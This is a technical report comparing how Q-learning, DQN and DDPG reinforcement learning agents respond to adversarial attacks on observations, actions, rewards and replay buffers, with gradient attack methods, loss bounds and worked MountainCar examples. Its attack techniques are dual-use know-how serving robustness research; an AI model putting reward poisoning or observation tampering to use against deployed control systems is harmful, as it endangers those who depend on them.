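# How Deep Q-Learning and Deterministic Policy Gradient Agents Differ as Targets of Attack

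## How the three algorithms learn and act, and what an attacker can alter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to maximize its total reward over time. One large family of methods does this by estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores these estimates in a table. The deep Q-network (DQN), from 2013, replaces the table with a neural network. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from 2015, extends the approach to actions that are real numbers, such as the torque on a robot's joint.

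An attacker can make a reinforcement learning agent fail by altering its observations, actions or rewards, sometimes with changes too small for a person to notice. Q-learning and DQN choose the highest-valued action from a finite list, whereas DDPG uses the action that a second network outputs. Published comparisons disagree about which design is more exposed. The answer depends partly on which quantities in the learning rules an attacker can alter.

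### A small control task

MountainCar is a standard test problem in which a car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill. The engine is too weak to push the car straight up, so the car must first roll back to the left to gain speed. In the discrete version, the agent has three actions (push left, coast, push right) and receives a reward of −1 at every step until the car reaches the flag. In the continuous version, the action is the force applied, a number between −1 and 1, and the reward is a bonus for reaching the flag minus a small penalty for the force used. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Russo and Proutiere, 2019) attacks agents in both versions.

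The usual formal model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, the probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of moving to each next state $s'$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. So the car's state has to include its velocity as well as its position, because position alone does not determine where the car will be a moment later.

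A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its face value. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of future rewards after taking that action in a given state and following a stated policy $\pi$ from then on:

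$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^{t} r_t \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a,\; \text{then } \pi\right].$$

If the agent knew the Q-values of the best possible policy, written $Q^{*}$, it could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action in every state. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, which ties the value of an action to the values available one step later:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right].$$

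### Q-learning

Q-learning turns the Bellman equation into an update. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent changes one entry of its table:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Suppose the table entry for pushing right in the car's current state is −40, and the best entry for the next state is −38. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the target is $-1 + 0.99 \times (-38) = -38.62$. This is 1.38 above the old entry, and the update adds a tenth of that difference, so the new entry is about −39.86.

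Only the −1 in this calculation came from the environment. The rest of the target comes from another entry in the same table, which may be wrong. Updating one value estimate from another is called bootstrapping, and all three algorithms do it. A false reward can therefore distort the value estimates of states other than the one in which the agent received it.

While learning, the agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability it picks one at random so that it also learns about the others. This rule is called ε-greedy, though in the rest of this report ε always stands for the attacker's budget. Q-learning is called off-policy because it estimates the values of the greedy policy while the agent follows a different one.

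### DQN

A table needs a separate entry for every state, so it can't handle states as detailed as a video game screen. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) instead trained a neural network to estimate Q-values from pixels. Its input is the last four frames of the game, because a single frame does not show which way things are moving. Its output layer has one unit per action (4 to 18 actions, depending on which of the seven games is played), so a single pass gives every action's Q-value. The agent then takes the action with the largest Q-value.

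Training minimises the squared difference between the network's estimate and a bootstrapped target:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^{-}) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)^{2}\right].$$

The weights $\theta$ are the ones being trained. At the end of an episode, the target is only the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses this with a factor that sets the bootstrapped term to zero.

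Two devices in the formula keep training stable. $D$ is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from which the algorithm draws random batches. Successive frames of a game are nearly alike, and random draws break up that correlation. $\theta^{-}$ stands for the weights of a target network. In the 2013 pseudo-code, the network under training also supplied the target, so every update also changed the target. The 2015 version of DQN added a separate copy, which the algorithm refreshes only at fixed intervals.

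The buffer matters for security because it lets the algorithm reuse each transition. Mnih's team kept the most recent million frames and drew 32 transitions per update. With one update per new transition, the algorithm draws each transition about 32 times on average before it leaves the buffer, whereas basic Q-learning uses each one once. Mnih's team also clipped rewards during training, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, to put games with different scoring on one scale. A false reward that passes through this clipping cannot exceed 1 in size.

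### DDPG

DQN chooses an action by finding the largest output in a list. Continuous actions can't be listed, so the agent would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find the best force or torque. Dividing the range into a few settings works for one dimension, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an arm with seven joints, where three settings per joint make $3^7 = 2187$ combinations. Five settings per joint would make 78,125.

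Their answer was to train a second network to propose the action. DDPG has an actor $\mu(s;\varphi)$, which maps a state to one continuous action, and a critic $Q(s,a;\theta)$, which takes a state and an action as input and estimates the Q-value of the pair. The critic's loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\Big(r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\mu(s';\varphi^{-});\theta^{-}\big) - Q(s,a;\theta)\Big)^{2}\right],$$

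and the actor follows the gradient

$$\nabla_{\varphi} J \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\left[\nabla_{a} Q(s,a;\theta)\big|_{a=\mu(s)} \;\nabla_{\varphi}\,\mu(s;\varphi)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected return of the policy. This is the chain rule. The factor $\nabla_a Q$ is the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action, at the action the actor now proposes. The factor $\nabla_\varphi \mu$ gives the effect of each of the actor's weights on that action. Suppose the actor proposes a force of 0.3 for the car and the critic's slope there is +2. A force of 0.31 would then raise the estimated value by about 0.02, and training nudges the actor's weights so that its output in that state goes up. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) states the same step as a loss, $-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,\mu(s))]$, which the algorithm minimises by backpropagating through the critic into the actor.

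The actor's update contains no reward term, so rewards affect the actor only through the critic. *HypEMBER* (2026) describes how the critic's mistakes can also pass to the actor and make learning unstable.

DDPG takes its replay buffer from DQN. It also keeps target copies of both networks, which it updates gradually rather than all at once: $\theta^{-} \leftarrow \tau\theta + (1-\tau)\theta^{-}$, with $\tau$ much smaller than 1, and likewise for $\varphi^{-}$. When Lillicrap and colleagues removed the target networks, the agent learned very poorly in many environments. The agent explores by adding random noise to the actor's output. DDPG learned more than 20 simulated physics tasks with the same settings. The critic's estimates matched the true returns well in simple tasks but less well in harder ones.

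### Where the designs overlap and where they part

DQN and DDPG are more alike than their usual textbook labels, value-based and actor-critic, suggest. Their loss functions differ in one term. DQN uses $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, while DDPG uses the critic's value for the action that the target actor proposes. Training pushes the actor towards the action with the highest estimated value, as *Reward Machines* (2020) points out, so DDPG's target approximates DQN's. If the actor always found the maximum, the two targets would be equal. Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) even call DDPG "value function based" in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*.

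From here on, "value-based" refers only to agents that have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest estimated Q-value. This includes Q-learning and DQN but excludes DDPG, although all three learn Q-values by bootstrapping.

| | Q-learning | DQN | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Finite list | Finite list | Real-valued vector |
| What it learns | Table of Q-values | Network with one Q-value output per action | Critic network and actor network |
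| Choice of action | Highest entry | Highest output | Output of the actor |
| Bootstrapped part of the target | Highest entry in the next state | Highest output of the target network | Target critic's value of the target actor's action |
| Exploration | Occasional random action | Occasional random action | Noise added to the action |
| Past transitions | Used once | Stored and reused | Stored and reused |

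DDPG thus differs from the other two algorithms in its decision rule and its action space. An altered observation either changes a value-based agent's choice of action or leaves it the same, while it shifts an actor's output by some amount. The two differences occur together, which makes the algorithms harder to compare. An experimenter who attacks DQN on the discrete version of MountainCar and DDPG on the continuous version has changed the decision rule, the set of actions and the reward all at once.

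Once a DDPG agent is trained, the actor alone picks the actions, so the owner could delete the critic without changing the agent's behaviour. A trained DQN agent still needs its value network, because it uses that network's estimates to choose actions.

### Related algorithms

Experiments on attacks often use close variants of these algorithms, such as Double DQN, which reduces a bias caused by the max in DQN's target. The largest of several noisy estimates tends to have a positive error, so the target comes out too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if all $m$ actions have the same true value and the errors are uniform between −1 and 1, the average overestimate is $(m-1)/(m+1)$. That is 0.5 for the car's three actions and 0.89 for 18 actions. In Double DQN, the network under training selects the next action and the target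 network evaluates it. The two networks are not independent, since one is an old copy of the other, so *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as only a partial fix.

DRQN adds memory to DQN. *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015) replaces DQN's first fully connected layer with an LSTM, a layer that carries information from one time step to the next, so the Q-values can depend on earlier observations as well as the current one.

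DDPG also overestimates Q-values, although its target contains no explicit max. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed this and proposed TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient) as a remedy. TD3 trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target. It also updates the actor less often than the critics, typically once for every two critic updates, and adds a little clipped noise to the target action. *Merging Deterministic Policy Gradient Estimations with Varied Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) explains that this noise enforces similar Q-values for similar actions. SAC (soft actor-critic) is another off-policy method for continuous actions. Its actor outputs a probability distribution instead of a single action, and its objective includes a bonus for randomness.

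A3C, TRPO and PPO are on-policy, meaning they learn from data that the current policy has just produced and keep no long-lived replay buffer. All three train stochastic policies, and the actions can be discrete or continuous.

- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs several copies of the agent in parallel. Its critic estimates the value of a state, $V(s)$, and not of each action.
- TRPO (trust region policy optimization) limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, as measured by the KL divergence between the old policy and the new.
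- PPO (proximal policy optimization) pursues the same aim more cheaply, with an objective that removes the incentive to move those probabilities beyond a set range.

### Where an attacker can interfere

An attacker might change four things in the learning rules: the observation, the action, the reward and the stored transition. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), sorts the literature in a similar way but adds a class for attacks on the model itself. It finds that most attacks target the state and comparatively few target rewards or actions.

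An observation attack changes what the agent perceives but not the environment. In the notation of Russo and Proutiere, the attacker replaces the true state $s$ with $\chi(s)$, and the agent acts according to $\pi(\chi(s))$. The next state and the reward still depend on the true state. Suppose the car is rolling slowly to the right, but a tampered sensor reports that it is rolling to the left. The agent pushes left, which would make sense if the report were correct, and the car loses speed.

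An action attack changes the agent's chosen action before the environment receives it, without altering what the agent perceives. When actions are continuous, the size of the change can be limited, so an attacker might add at most 0.05 to the force. When the agent chooses from a list, there is no slightly different version of "push right", so the limit has to be on how many steps the attacker alters or which actions can be substituted.

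In reward poisoning, the attacker falsifies the reward $r$ while the agent is learning. The attack has no effect on a trained agent with fixed weights, because neither the argmax nor the actor takes the reward as an input. An attacker with access to the replay buffer can falsify the two states and the action in each stored record as well as the reward, and can choose which records to falsify after seeing what happened. This attack is possible against DQN and DDPG but not against basic Q-learning, which has no replay buffer.

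Attacks also differ in whether they happen during or after training. Altering a trained agent's observation or action affects that step and the states that follow from it, but doesn't change the weights, so the agent's policy is intact once the attacker stops. Attacks during training change the weights, so their effects can last after the attacker loses access.

The same alteration can have different effects at the two stages. During training, a false observation misdirects the agent's current action and then enters the replay buffer twice, as the state reached in one transition and as the starting state of the next. The effect of an action attack depends on which action the buffer records. If it records the action the environment executed, the data remain accurate and the attacker has only changed what the agent explores. If it records the action the agent chose, the data attribute the consequences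 of the executed action to the chosen one.

### How much the attacker may change, and what the attacker knows

A large enough change to the input will defeat any agent, so a fair test sets a limit. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change $\delta$ the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute change to any component, the $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker change every component by up to ε, while an $\ell_1$ budget lets the attacker put the whole change into a few components.

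The same ε allows changes of different sizes under different norms. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) makes the limits comparable by allowing ε under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$ under the $\ell_2$ norm and $\varepsilon d$ under the $\ell_1$ norm, where $d$ is the number of input components. The paper's agents read four images of 84 by 84 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so $d$ is 28,224. At ε = 0.001, the $\ell_\infty$ attacker may change every pixel by up to 0.001, the $\ell_2$ attacker may make a change with a Euclidean length of up to 0.168, and the $\ell_1$ attacker may make changes whose absolute values sum to at most 28.2, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white.

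MountainCar's state has two components instead of 28,224, and at the same ε the $\ell_1$ budget would be 0.002. This makes comparisons difficult, because DQN experiments often use images and DDPG experiments often use short lists of joint angles and speeds. The components of such lists also have different units. In the usual version of MountainCar, the position ranges over 1.8 units and the velocity over 0.14, so an unscaled change of 0.05 is 3% of the position range and 36% of the velocity range. Pattanaik and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling the state to between 0 and 1 before applying an $\ell_2$ budget.

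An attack is white-box if the attacker has access to the target's networks and black-box if not. Huang and colleagues tested two black-box attackers. One knows the training algorithm and the architecture but not the random starting weights, and the other does not know the algorithm either. Both train their own network on the same task, compute the alteration for that network and apply it to the target. This works to the extent that alterations transfer between networks.

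Russo and Proutiere define white-box and black-box attacks more strictly. Their white-box attacker knows the policy and the task's dynamics and rewards. Their black-box attacker knows none of these, and learns an attack by reinforcement learning from the states and rewards it observes as the agent runs. The black-box results in the two papers therefore concern different attackers.

### One-step and iterated gradient attacks

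The most common way to compute an alteration is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which researchers first developed against image classifiers. It is based on how a linear function responds to small changes in its input. If the output is $w^{\top}x$ and no component of $x$ may change by more than ε, the output rises most when each component moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so $\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $w = (3,-2)$ and ε = 0.1, $\delta = (0.1,-0.1)$ and the output rises by 0.5. In general, the gain is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so inputs with thousands of components can be very vulnerable because many negligible changes add up.

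A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its gradient approximates it. The attacker picks a cost $C(x)$ that is high when the agent behaves badly and takes one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x C(x)\big).$$

The attacker steps along the gradient, rescaled to the permitted length, under an $\ell_2$ constraint, but changes only the components with the largest gradients under an $\ell_1$ constraint.

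Gradient-based attacks need a small adjustment to work against DQN. The chosen action stays the same for nearly all tiny changes to the input and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker how to change the input. Huang and colleagues passed the Q-values through a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to 1 and vary smoothly with the input. Their loss function rises as the weight on the agent's preferred action falls. They used the softmax only to compute the attack, and the agent still took the action with the highest Q-value. The output of DDPG's actor already varies continuously with its input, so the attacker can differentiate it directly.

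Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. Starting from the true input $x_0 = x$, or from a random point near it, the attacker computes

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_k + \beta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x C(x_k)\big)\Big),$$

where β is a step size smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ brings any component that has strayed more than ε from its true value back to the edge of the permitted range. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so PGD can follow the curve of the function where FGSM relies on a single straight-line guess. Twenty steps cost roughly twenty times as much computation as one. A single step with β = ε from the true input is FGSM.

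In their usual form, both methods treat each moment of the task separately, looking for the alteration that most increases the chosen cost function at that moment. Russo and Proutiere object that this may not be the alteration that most reduces the agent's total reward over an episode. For example, a push in the wrong direction at the bottom of the valley may delay the car by a few steps, while the same push just short of the flag can send it back down the hill.

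## What the mathematics says about altered observations

An altered observation reduces an agent's reward only through the action it causes. The loss depends on how much the action changes and how much worse the new action is. A single formula covers both factors for Q-learning, DQN and DDPG.

### One formula for the loss

Let $\pi$ be the trained agent's policy and $\chi$ the attack, so that in state $s$ the agent takes the action $\pi(\chi(s))$ instead of $\pi(s)$. The value of state $s$ is $V^{\pi}(s) = Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s))$ without the attack and $V^{\pi\circ\chi}(s)$ under it.

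Suppose the attacked agent passes through states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ and takes actions $a_t = \pi(\chi(s_t))$. By the definition of a Q-value, $Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$. The value lost at step $t$, which is $V^{\pi}(s_t) - Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t)$, therefore equals $V^{\pi}(s_t) - r_t - \gamma V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$ on average. If we weight these losses by $\gamma^t$ and add them up, each $V^{\pi}(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next term. What remains is $V^{\pi}(s_0)$ minus the discounted rewards that the agent actually collected, so

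$$V^{\pi}(s_0) - V^{\pi\circ\chi}(s_0) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\chi}}\Big[Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(s)) - Q^{\pi}(s,\pi(\chi(s)))\Big].$$

Here $d_{\chi}$ is the distribution of states the agent visits under attack, with the state at step $t$ weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. The formula is a special case of the performance-difference lemma, which compares the values of any two policies. In this case, the second policy is the same agent with a falsified input. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state the lemma.

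With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100, so an average loss of 0.5 per step adds up to a total loss of 50. The average covers the states the agent reaches under attack, which may be rare in normal operation. An attacker can use early mistakes to steer the agent towards states where later mistakes cause larger losses.

The formula uses the true Q-values. The agent's network only estimates them, and its estimates affect the result only through the actions they lead to. If the agent's policy is not optimal, some terms can be negative, because a false observation may happen to cause a better action than the true observation would.

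### Why value-based agents have a threshold

The action gap of a state is the difference in Q-value between its best and second-best actions. For a value-based agent, the gap in the network's estimates determines whether an altered observation can change the action.

Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for the estimated Q-values, meaning that no action's estimate changes by more than $L$ times the change in the observation. A perturbation of size ε can lower the estimate for the best action by at most $L\varepsilon$ and raise the estimate for a rival by at most $L\varepsilon$. The two can't meet if

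$$\varepsilon < \frac{\text{action gap}}{2L}.$$

Below this limit, the agent takes the same action it would have taken without the alteration, and the loss at that step is zero. Above it, the agent may switch to any listed action whose estimated value has reached that of the original action. The new action can be physically very different, such as a full push to the left instead of a full push to the right.

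Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, turn this kind of limit into CLEVER-Q, a score for trained Q-networks. The score uses local Lipschitz constants, which cover only states near the one in question and so give a less pessimistic limit than a constant for the whole state space. They adapted it from a score for image classifiers and compute it using extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values.

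The limit can be small, because a single wrong action often reduces the return only slightly. Suppose one wrong push delays the mountain car by one step, so the gap is 1, and the Q-values rise by 60 as the position changes by 1.8 units. Then $L$ is at least 33, and the guarantee covers changes in position of at most 0.015. This limit is smaller than necessary if the Q-values of all three actions rise together, since a common rise doesn't change their order. A sharper condition replaces $2L$ with the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the Q-values of the two actions being compared.

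Smoothing the network also gives a usable limit. The agent averages its Q-values over many copies of the observation, each with random Gaussian noise added. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) shows that if the original Q-values lie between 0 and 1, the averaged ones have a Lipschitz constant of at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level. At $\sigma = 0.1$ that is about 8, so an action gap of 0.2 protects against changes of up to 0.0125. More noise lowers the Lipschitz constant, but *CROP* (2021) notes that it also shrinks the gap between the top two actions. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) instead tries to widen the gap directly during training.

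The same reasoning limits the damage when the action does switch. For an action to overtake the best one, its estimated Q-value must have been within $2L\varepsilon$ of the best to begin with. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the true Q-value, the loss at that step is at most $2L\varepsilon + 2\eta$, and the total loss is at most

$$\frac{2L\varepsilon + 2\eta}{1-\gamma}.$$

When the network's value estimates are accurate, the actions that are easiest to swap are nearly equally good, so a jump to a very different action does not necessarily lose much reward. The danger arises when two actions have nearly equal estimates but clearly different true values.

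### Why an actor's output shifts

DDPG's actor has no such threshold. Unless the actor happens to be flat around the current state, some small change in the observation changes the action. If $L_\mu$ is a Lipschitz constant for the actor, then

$$\|\mu(\chi(s)) - \mu(s)\| \le L_{\mu}\,\varepsilon.$$

The cost of this shift depends on the shape of $Q^{\pi}$ as a function of the action. Let $G$ be the size of its slope at the action the actor normally takes, and let $M$ be the largest curvature nearby. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

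$$\text{loss at one step} \;\le\; G\,L_{\mu}\,\varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,M\,L_{\mu}^{2}\,\varepsilon^{2}.$$

If the actor has found the best action and that action lies inside the permitted range, the Q-value peaks there, so the slope $G$ is zero and only the second term remains. Halving ε cuts that term to a quarter, so a well-trained actor should lose very little to very small changes. A value-based agent has a comparable advantage, since in most states the attacker may be unable to change its action.

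### A one-step example

In a simple one-step task, the state $s$ is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, the agent chooses an action $a$ from the same range, and the reward is $1-(a-s)^2$. The best action is to match the state. Because the task ends after one step, the Q-value equals the reward. The attacker may shift the observed state by up to ε = 0.05.

An actor that outputs $a = s$ earns the full reward of 1. An attack shifts its action by 0.05, which lowers its reward by $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ in every state.

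Now take a value-based agent whose only actions are −1 and 1, with perfect Q-values. The difference between the two is

$$\big[1-(1-s)^2\big] - \big[1-(-1-s)^2\big] = 4s,$$

so the agent picks 1 when $s$ is positive and −1 when it is negative, and the action gap is $4|s|$. The attacker can reverse the choice only if $|s|$ is at most 0.05, which is true of 5% of states. The reversal then costs $4|s|$, which is at most 0.2. Averaged over all states, the loss is 0.005.

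The example also shows how conservative the gap condition can be. Each action's Q-value has a slope of up to 4 in the state range, so the condition with $L = 4$ guarantees that the action stays the same only when $|s|$ exceeds 0.1. The sharper condition uses the slope of the difference between the two Q-values, which is also 4, and gives the exact threshold, $4|s|/4 = |s|$.

The two-action value-based agent's average loss is twice the actor's, and its worst loss is 80 times the actor's worst. The average is the right measure in this one-step task because the attacker cannot influence the states. In a longer task, an attacker who could keep the value-based agent near a switching point could inflict close to its worst loss at every step. In the one-step task, an attacker needs to alter only 5% of the value-based agent's observations to do the most damage possible, but must alter all of the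 actor's. The attack on the value-based agent could therefore be harder to detect.

With a longer list of five evenly spaced actions, the average loss is still 0.005. The attacker can switch the choice in 20% of states, but each switch is to a neighbouring action and causes a loss of at most 0.05. In this example, the average loss is $2\varepsilon^2$ for any evenly spaced list, provided that ε is no more than half the spacing. The actor's loss is $\varepsilon^2$, so within that limit the average loss with a list of actions is twice the actor's, whatever the value of ε.

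| Agent | Average reward without attack | States where the attack does harm | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, $a = s$ | 1.00 | 100% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Two listed actions | 0.67 | 5% | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| Five listed actions | 0.98 | 20% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Steep actor, $a = 10s$ cut off at ±1 | 0.73 | 10% | 0.70 | 0.043 |

### When the actor loses its advantage

The last row of the table shows an actor ten times as steep as it should be around $s = 0$. At $s = 0$ it correctly outputs 0, but if the attacker reports 0.05 it outputs 0.5 and loses 0.25. The agent with two actions loses nothing in that state, because −1 and 1 are equally bad there. On average the steep actor loses about 0.043, more than eight times as much as either value-based agent. It has a continuous action and no separate switching rule, yet it behaves almost like an agent with two actions. The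 DDPG update defined by Lillicrap's team does not penalise a steep actor, so the size of $L_\mu$ depends on the task and on how training went.

The steep actor's largest loss comes from a state where its action was already wrong. At $s = 0.05$ it outputs 0.5, and changing the reported state to 0.1 moves its action to 1, which lowers the reward by another 0.70. Of this, 0.45 comes from the slope term in the Taylor expansion, which would have been zero if the actor had started at the peak.

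An inaccurate critic causes the same problem even when the actor isn't steep. The actor is trained to maximize the critic's estimate, so its action may be at the peak of the estimate but on a slope of the true Q-value. If the critic's peak is 0.3 too high and the actor outputs $a = s + 0.3$, a further shift of 0.05 lowers the true Q-value by $0.35^2 - 0.3^2 = 0.0325$. That is 13 times the loss of the accurate actor, although both actors have a slope of 1. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG's critic was less accurate in harder tasks, so the approximation is weakest in the tasks where it would be most useful.

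The slope may also be nonzero when the best action is at the edge of the permitted range. Suppose the state in the example could reach 1.5 while actions still stopped at 1. The best permitted action would be 1, and reducing it by 0.05 would cause a loss of 0.0525, 21 times the loss at an interior peak. Many control tasks have best actions at the limits, since the fastest way to move something is often full force in one direction and then full force in the other. The actors that Russo and Proutiere attacked are partly protected because they end in a tanh layer, which flattens out near −1 and 1. An actor whose output is very close to a limit therefore hardly responds to a small change in the input. The danger is greatest near the point where the actor switches from one limit to the other.

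Finally, the Taylor expansion requires the Q-value to change smoothly with the action, but in some tasks it changes abruptly. If a force of 0.30 just carries the car over the hill and a force of 0.29 lets it roll back, a small change in the action can force the car to make another full run-up. The curvature $M$ is then very large or undefined, which makes the bound useless.

### Russo and Proutiere's bound

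Russo and Proutiere use a different argument to reach their conclusion about DDPG. They measure how much an attack changes the agent's behaviour by the total variation distance between its action distributions with and without the attack. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in each action's probability. If an agent normally pushes right with probability 0.9 and left with probability 0.1, and under attack the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no action in common.

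Let $T(s)$ be the largest total variation distance the attacker can cause in state $s$ within the budget ε, let $\|T\|_\infty$ be its maximum over all states, and let $R$ be the largest size of the expected reward. Their Proposition 5.1 states that

$$\|V^{\pi} - V^{\pi\circ\chi}\|_{\infty} \le \frac{2\,\|T\|_{\infty}}{1-\gamma}\Big(R + \gamma\|V^{\pi}\|_{\infty}\Big).$$

The proof subtracts the Bellman equation of the attacked policy from that of the original. The two policies differ in their immediate reward by at most $2R\,T(s)$, because the expectation of a bounded quantity can't change by more than twice its bound times the total variation distance. By the same argument, the change of action alters the expected value of the next state by at most $2\|V^{\pi}\|_\infty T(s)$. The remaining term is the difference between the two policies' values in the next state, discounted by $\gamma$.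 Moving that term to the left-hand side and dividing by $1-\gamma$ gives the result.

They then call a policy smooth if the total variation distance between its actions in any two states is at most $L$ times the distance between the states. $L$ describes the policy, not the Q-values. For a smooth policy, $L\varepsilon$ replaces $\|T\|_\infty$, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the budget. Russo and Proutiere infer that methods known to produce smooth policies, with DDPG as their example, should resist attacks better. They suggest that the bound may explain why their DDPG agents lost less reward than their DQN agents.

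The inference doesn't follow, because DDPG's policy is deterministic. The total variation distance between two different deterministic actions is 1 however close they are, because their distributions don't overlap. By this measure, forces of 0.300 and 0.301 are as far apart as full left and full right. The actor $a = s$ from the example outputs different actions in states 0.001 apart, so $L$ would have to be at least 1,000, and for states 0.000001 apart it would have to be at least a million. No finite $L$ works for a continuous actor whose output varies with the state, so the second form of the bound never applies to DDPG in a continuous state space.

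The first form does apply, but with $\|T\|_\infty = 1$. This norm is also 1 for a DQN agent if the attacker can change its action in even one state, so in the example the actor and the two-action DQN agent get the same bound. Compared state by state, the DQN agent even looks better, since its $T(s)$ is 0 in 95% of states while the actor's is 1 in all of them. Yet the actor loses half as much reward on average. Total variation distance measures only whether the action changed, not how much worse the new action is.

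The bound is also too loose to be informative at its maximum. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, all values lie between −100 and 100, so no attack can lower a value by more than 200. With $\|T\|_\infty = 1$ and $\|V^{\pi}\|_\infty = 100$, the proposition bounds the loss only at 20,000.

Part of the difficulty is that "smooth" has two meanings. In a footnote, Russo and Proutiere call a policy smooth when its action varies smoothly with the state, as it does for a gently sloping actor. The proposition requires action probabilities that vary smoothly with the state, as they do for a suitable randomised policy. Their intuition is sound under the first meaning, and the actor-sensitivity bound above supports it, subject to the conditions on the slope, the critic and the shape of the Q-value. But that bound and the corresponding one for value-based agents contain different constants,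 and neither set is smaller in general.

### The attacker's own decision problem

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, call this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process. The only addition to an ordinary MDP is a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may present when the true state is $s$. In most experiments, $B(s)$ contains everything within ε of $s$. The attacker chooses from $B(s)$ by a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

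Against an agent with a fixed policy, finding the worst possible attack is itself an MDP. The attacker's "action" is the observation to present, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's. Russo and Proutiere had already set up the problem in this way. For a deterministic agent they show that the attacker's Q-value for presenting observation $\bar{s}$ in state $s$ is

$$Q^{\chi}(s,\bar{s}) = -\,Q^{\pi\circ\chi}(s,\pi(\bar{s})).$$

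The Q-value on the right is calculated for an attack that continues afterwards. An attacker who minimises $Q^{\pi}$ instead, as the common formula might suggest, acts as if the agent's observations will be unaltered from the next step on. The common formula still gives the exact loss from such an attack, but a different attack may cause a larger loss.

Russo and Proutiere show the difference on a 6-by-6 grid. The agent loses a point per step until it reaches one of two corners, and the attacker may misreport the agent's position by one square. The short-sighted attacker searched every permitted observation, so poor gradients could not limit it, but it still did less damage than the optimal attack.

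The agent faces the hard problem. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy, but Zhang and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails once an attacker controls the observations. Their example has three states and two actions. Action 2 gives a reward of 1 in the first state, action 1 gives a reward of 1 in the other two, and the wrong action gives nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the best policy without an attack has a value of 100 in every state. An attacker who can report any state as any other can make this policy choose the wrong action every time, reducing its value to zero.

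A policy that tosses a coin in every state is worth 50, and the attacker can't affect it because it ignores the observation. Of the eight deterministic policies, the attacker can hold six to zero from every starting state. The one that always takes action 2 is worth about 33. The one that always takes action 1 is worth 0 in the first state and 100 in the other two. No policy is best in all three states, so an optimal policy in the usual sense doesn't exist.

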